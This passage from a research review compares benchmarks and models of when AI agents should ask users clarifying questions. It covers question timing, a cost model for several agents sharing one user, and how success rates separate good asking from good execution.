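On MCP-Atlas, a goal detail helps far more when the model gets it 10% of the way through the run than at 30%. These runs last 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action. The sample is also small, and the drop from 78% to 50% means 9 successes out of 18 instead of 14.

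Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The MCP-Atlas figure for input details at 90% fits this, but the SWE-Bench Pro results contradict it, since even an answer at 90% beats no answer by 12 to 25 points. Perhaps code is easier to revise than the results of a short chain of tool calls.

They also let three models decide when to ask in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, these questions came too late for details about the goal. But in TheAgentCompany, supplying the goal detail from the start raised success only from 12% to 20%, and the timing of a later answer made no clear difference, so late questions may have done little harm there.

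Asking early can also lower an agent's score elsewhere. The *LHAW* judge records a timing fault if an agent asks three or more questions in the first 10% of a run without exploring first, even though answers about the goal are most useful then.

### Several agents and one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a user who runs several agents and can't answer all of them at once. In each period, an agent can search records for a detail it is missing or do work that doesn't depend on that detail, and it can also send the user a question. The user is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period.

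The aim is to minimise the total of four costs:

- *w* for each period in which a task is unfinished
- *c* for each search
- κ for each question sent, which represents the interruption
- η for each answer, which represents the user's time

An agent can keep searching while it waits for a reply to its question, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. In that case, the user has still been interrupted but doesn't have to reply.

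Suppose the records contain the missing detail with probability *p*, and one search finds it with probability α if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance starts at 30% and falls to 21%, 14%, 8% and 4%. If the agent has no other work and its question is already waiting, another search is worthwhile when

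*q*(*k*)(η + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

The left side is the chance of success multiplied by what success saves, which is the user's reply and the expected wait for it. With *w* = η = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the agent should give up after five failed searches. It should ask its first question immediately if κ, the penalty for interrupting the user, is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if κ is 8.

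In this model, asking the user before searching can be the right choice, even if it looks lazy. In one example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the detail. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but an agent with one unit of other work should ask at once, because the user may reply while it works. Asking at once is the best plan even though it raises the chance that the user has to answer from 50% to 75%. A benchmark that rewarded agents for asking less often would give a worse plan a higher score.

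Which question the user should answer first also depends on what else is waiting. In another example, task A is urgent but its missing detail is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its detail probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the user should answer A's question first. If there is also a task C, which only the user can resolve, it's better to answer B's first. The model can then search the records for A's missing detail, and if it finds it, the user is free to answer C's question.

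Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues estimate the total cost from single tasks and pairs of tasks. They add the cost of each task with its own user to the extra cost of having each pair share a user. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the resulting policy's average cost was 0.07% higher than that of the best possible plan. The average cost was 31% higher when always asking and 43% higher when searching once before asking.

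They also tested the policy with language model agents that chose suppliers. When the user was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy's average cost was 40.3, compared with 46.6 for always asking. When the user was always available and searching was just as expensive, both methods cost 13.4. Each setting had only ten cases, and the savings varied widely.

The model doesn't let an agent proceed on an assumption and repair the work later, so the analysis can't show when stating an assumption would be better than asking a question.

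### Does success measure asking or execution?

An agent that can ask questions may still fail because the task is too hard, so its success rate needs to be compared with the rate under full instructions. Edwards and Schuster (2026) make this comparison for coding in *Ask or Assume?*. They removed information from the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified and tested a system in which one agent writes the code while another watches its progress for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system resolved 69.4% of the issues, and a single agent that did both jobs resolved 61.2%.

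*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports two further baselines from the revised paper. Claude resolved 54.8% of tasks when it couldn't ask and 70.4% with full instructions. The separate detector therefore recovered 94% of that difference, and the single agent recovered 41%.

The system asked about 68.8% of the issues. The published rates imply that success on these issues rose from about 44% without questions to 66% with them. Claude resolved 78% of the remaining issues without asking, so the detector seems to have chosen well which issues to ask about. But some issues may just be easier, and only the full-instruction results for the same issues would show whether the skipped questions mattered.

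The success rate also doesn't account for how many questions the system asked. Claude asked about 1,050 questions to resolve 73 more issues than it did without asking, or roughly 14 questions per extra issue. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the same system also resolved 69.4%, but asked about 3,800 questions. If each question had a penalty equal to 5% of a resolved issue, Claude's system would still score higher than it did without asking, while Kimi's score would fall by more than half.

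DiscoBench shows more clearly how execution affects the ranking, because some models also answered versions of its questions without the ambiguity.

| Model | Ambiguous version | Clear version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 71.4% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 81.0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 74.4% | 0.48 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 42.9% | 0.38 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1% | 45.5% | 0.35 |

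Doubao scores highest on the ambiguous version but lower than Gemini and DeepSeek on the clear one, so its lead probably comes from handling ambiguity well. MiniMax and Hunyuan score low largely because they do poorly on the searches themselves.

The same adjustment changes the models' ranking on MCP-Atlas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks fourth of five on success when it can ask, but it recovers the largest share of its loss, 67%. This comparison is less fair because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once. Those three models therefore start from an inflated success rate of 100%, which exaggerates their loss.

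The designs also differ in what they reward:

| Work | When a question is needed | What a question costs | What a stated assumption earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Agents always fail without the detail | Nothing in the success rate, but separate measures count questions | Nothing, and the judge may mark it as a fault |
| Edwards and Schuster | No label, since every task lacks information | Nothing in the success rate | Nothing |
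| *ClarEval* | Every item | Turns | Counts as a failure to clarify |
| *When Search Agents Should Ask* | The checkpoint is ambiguous | A lower detection score if the question is needless | Nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | Asking lowers the total cost | Interruption, reply and delay to other tasks | Not an available action |

Few models appear in more than one of these tests, and the overlapping results don't rank them consistently. GPT-5.2 asked more often than the Gemini models in *LHAW*, but Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more than GPT-5.4 on DiscoBench. The model versions and prompts differ, and content filters blocked 37 of GPT-5.4's questions.

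The same model can behave differently on different tasks. In *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's asking rate was 73% on MCP-Atlas and 11% on SWE-Bench Pro. In *ClarEval*, agents' results from one message correlated weakly (0.32) with their results from a longer conversation. A high score on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will ask well in another kind of work.
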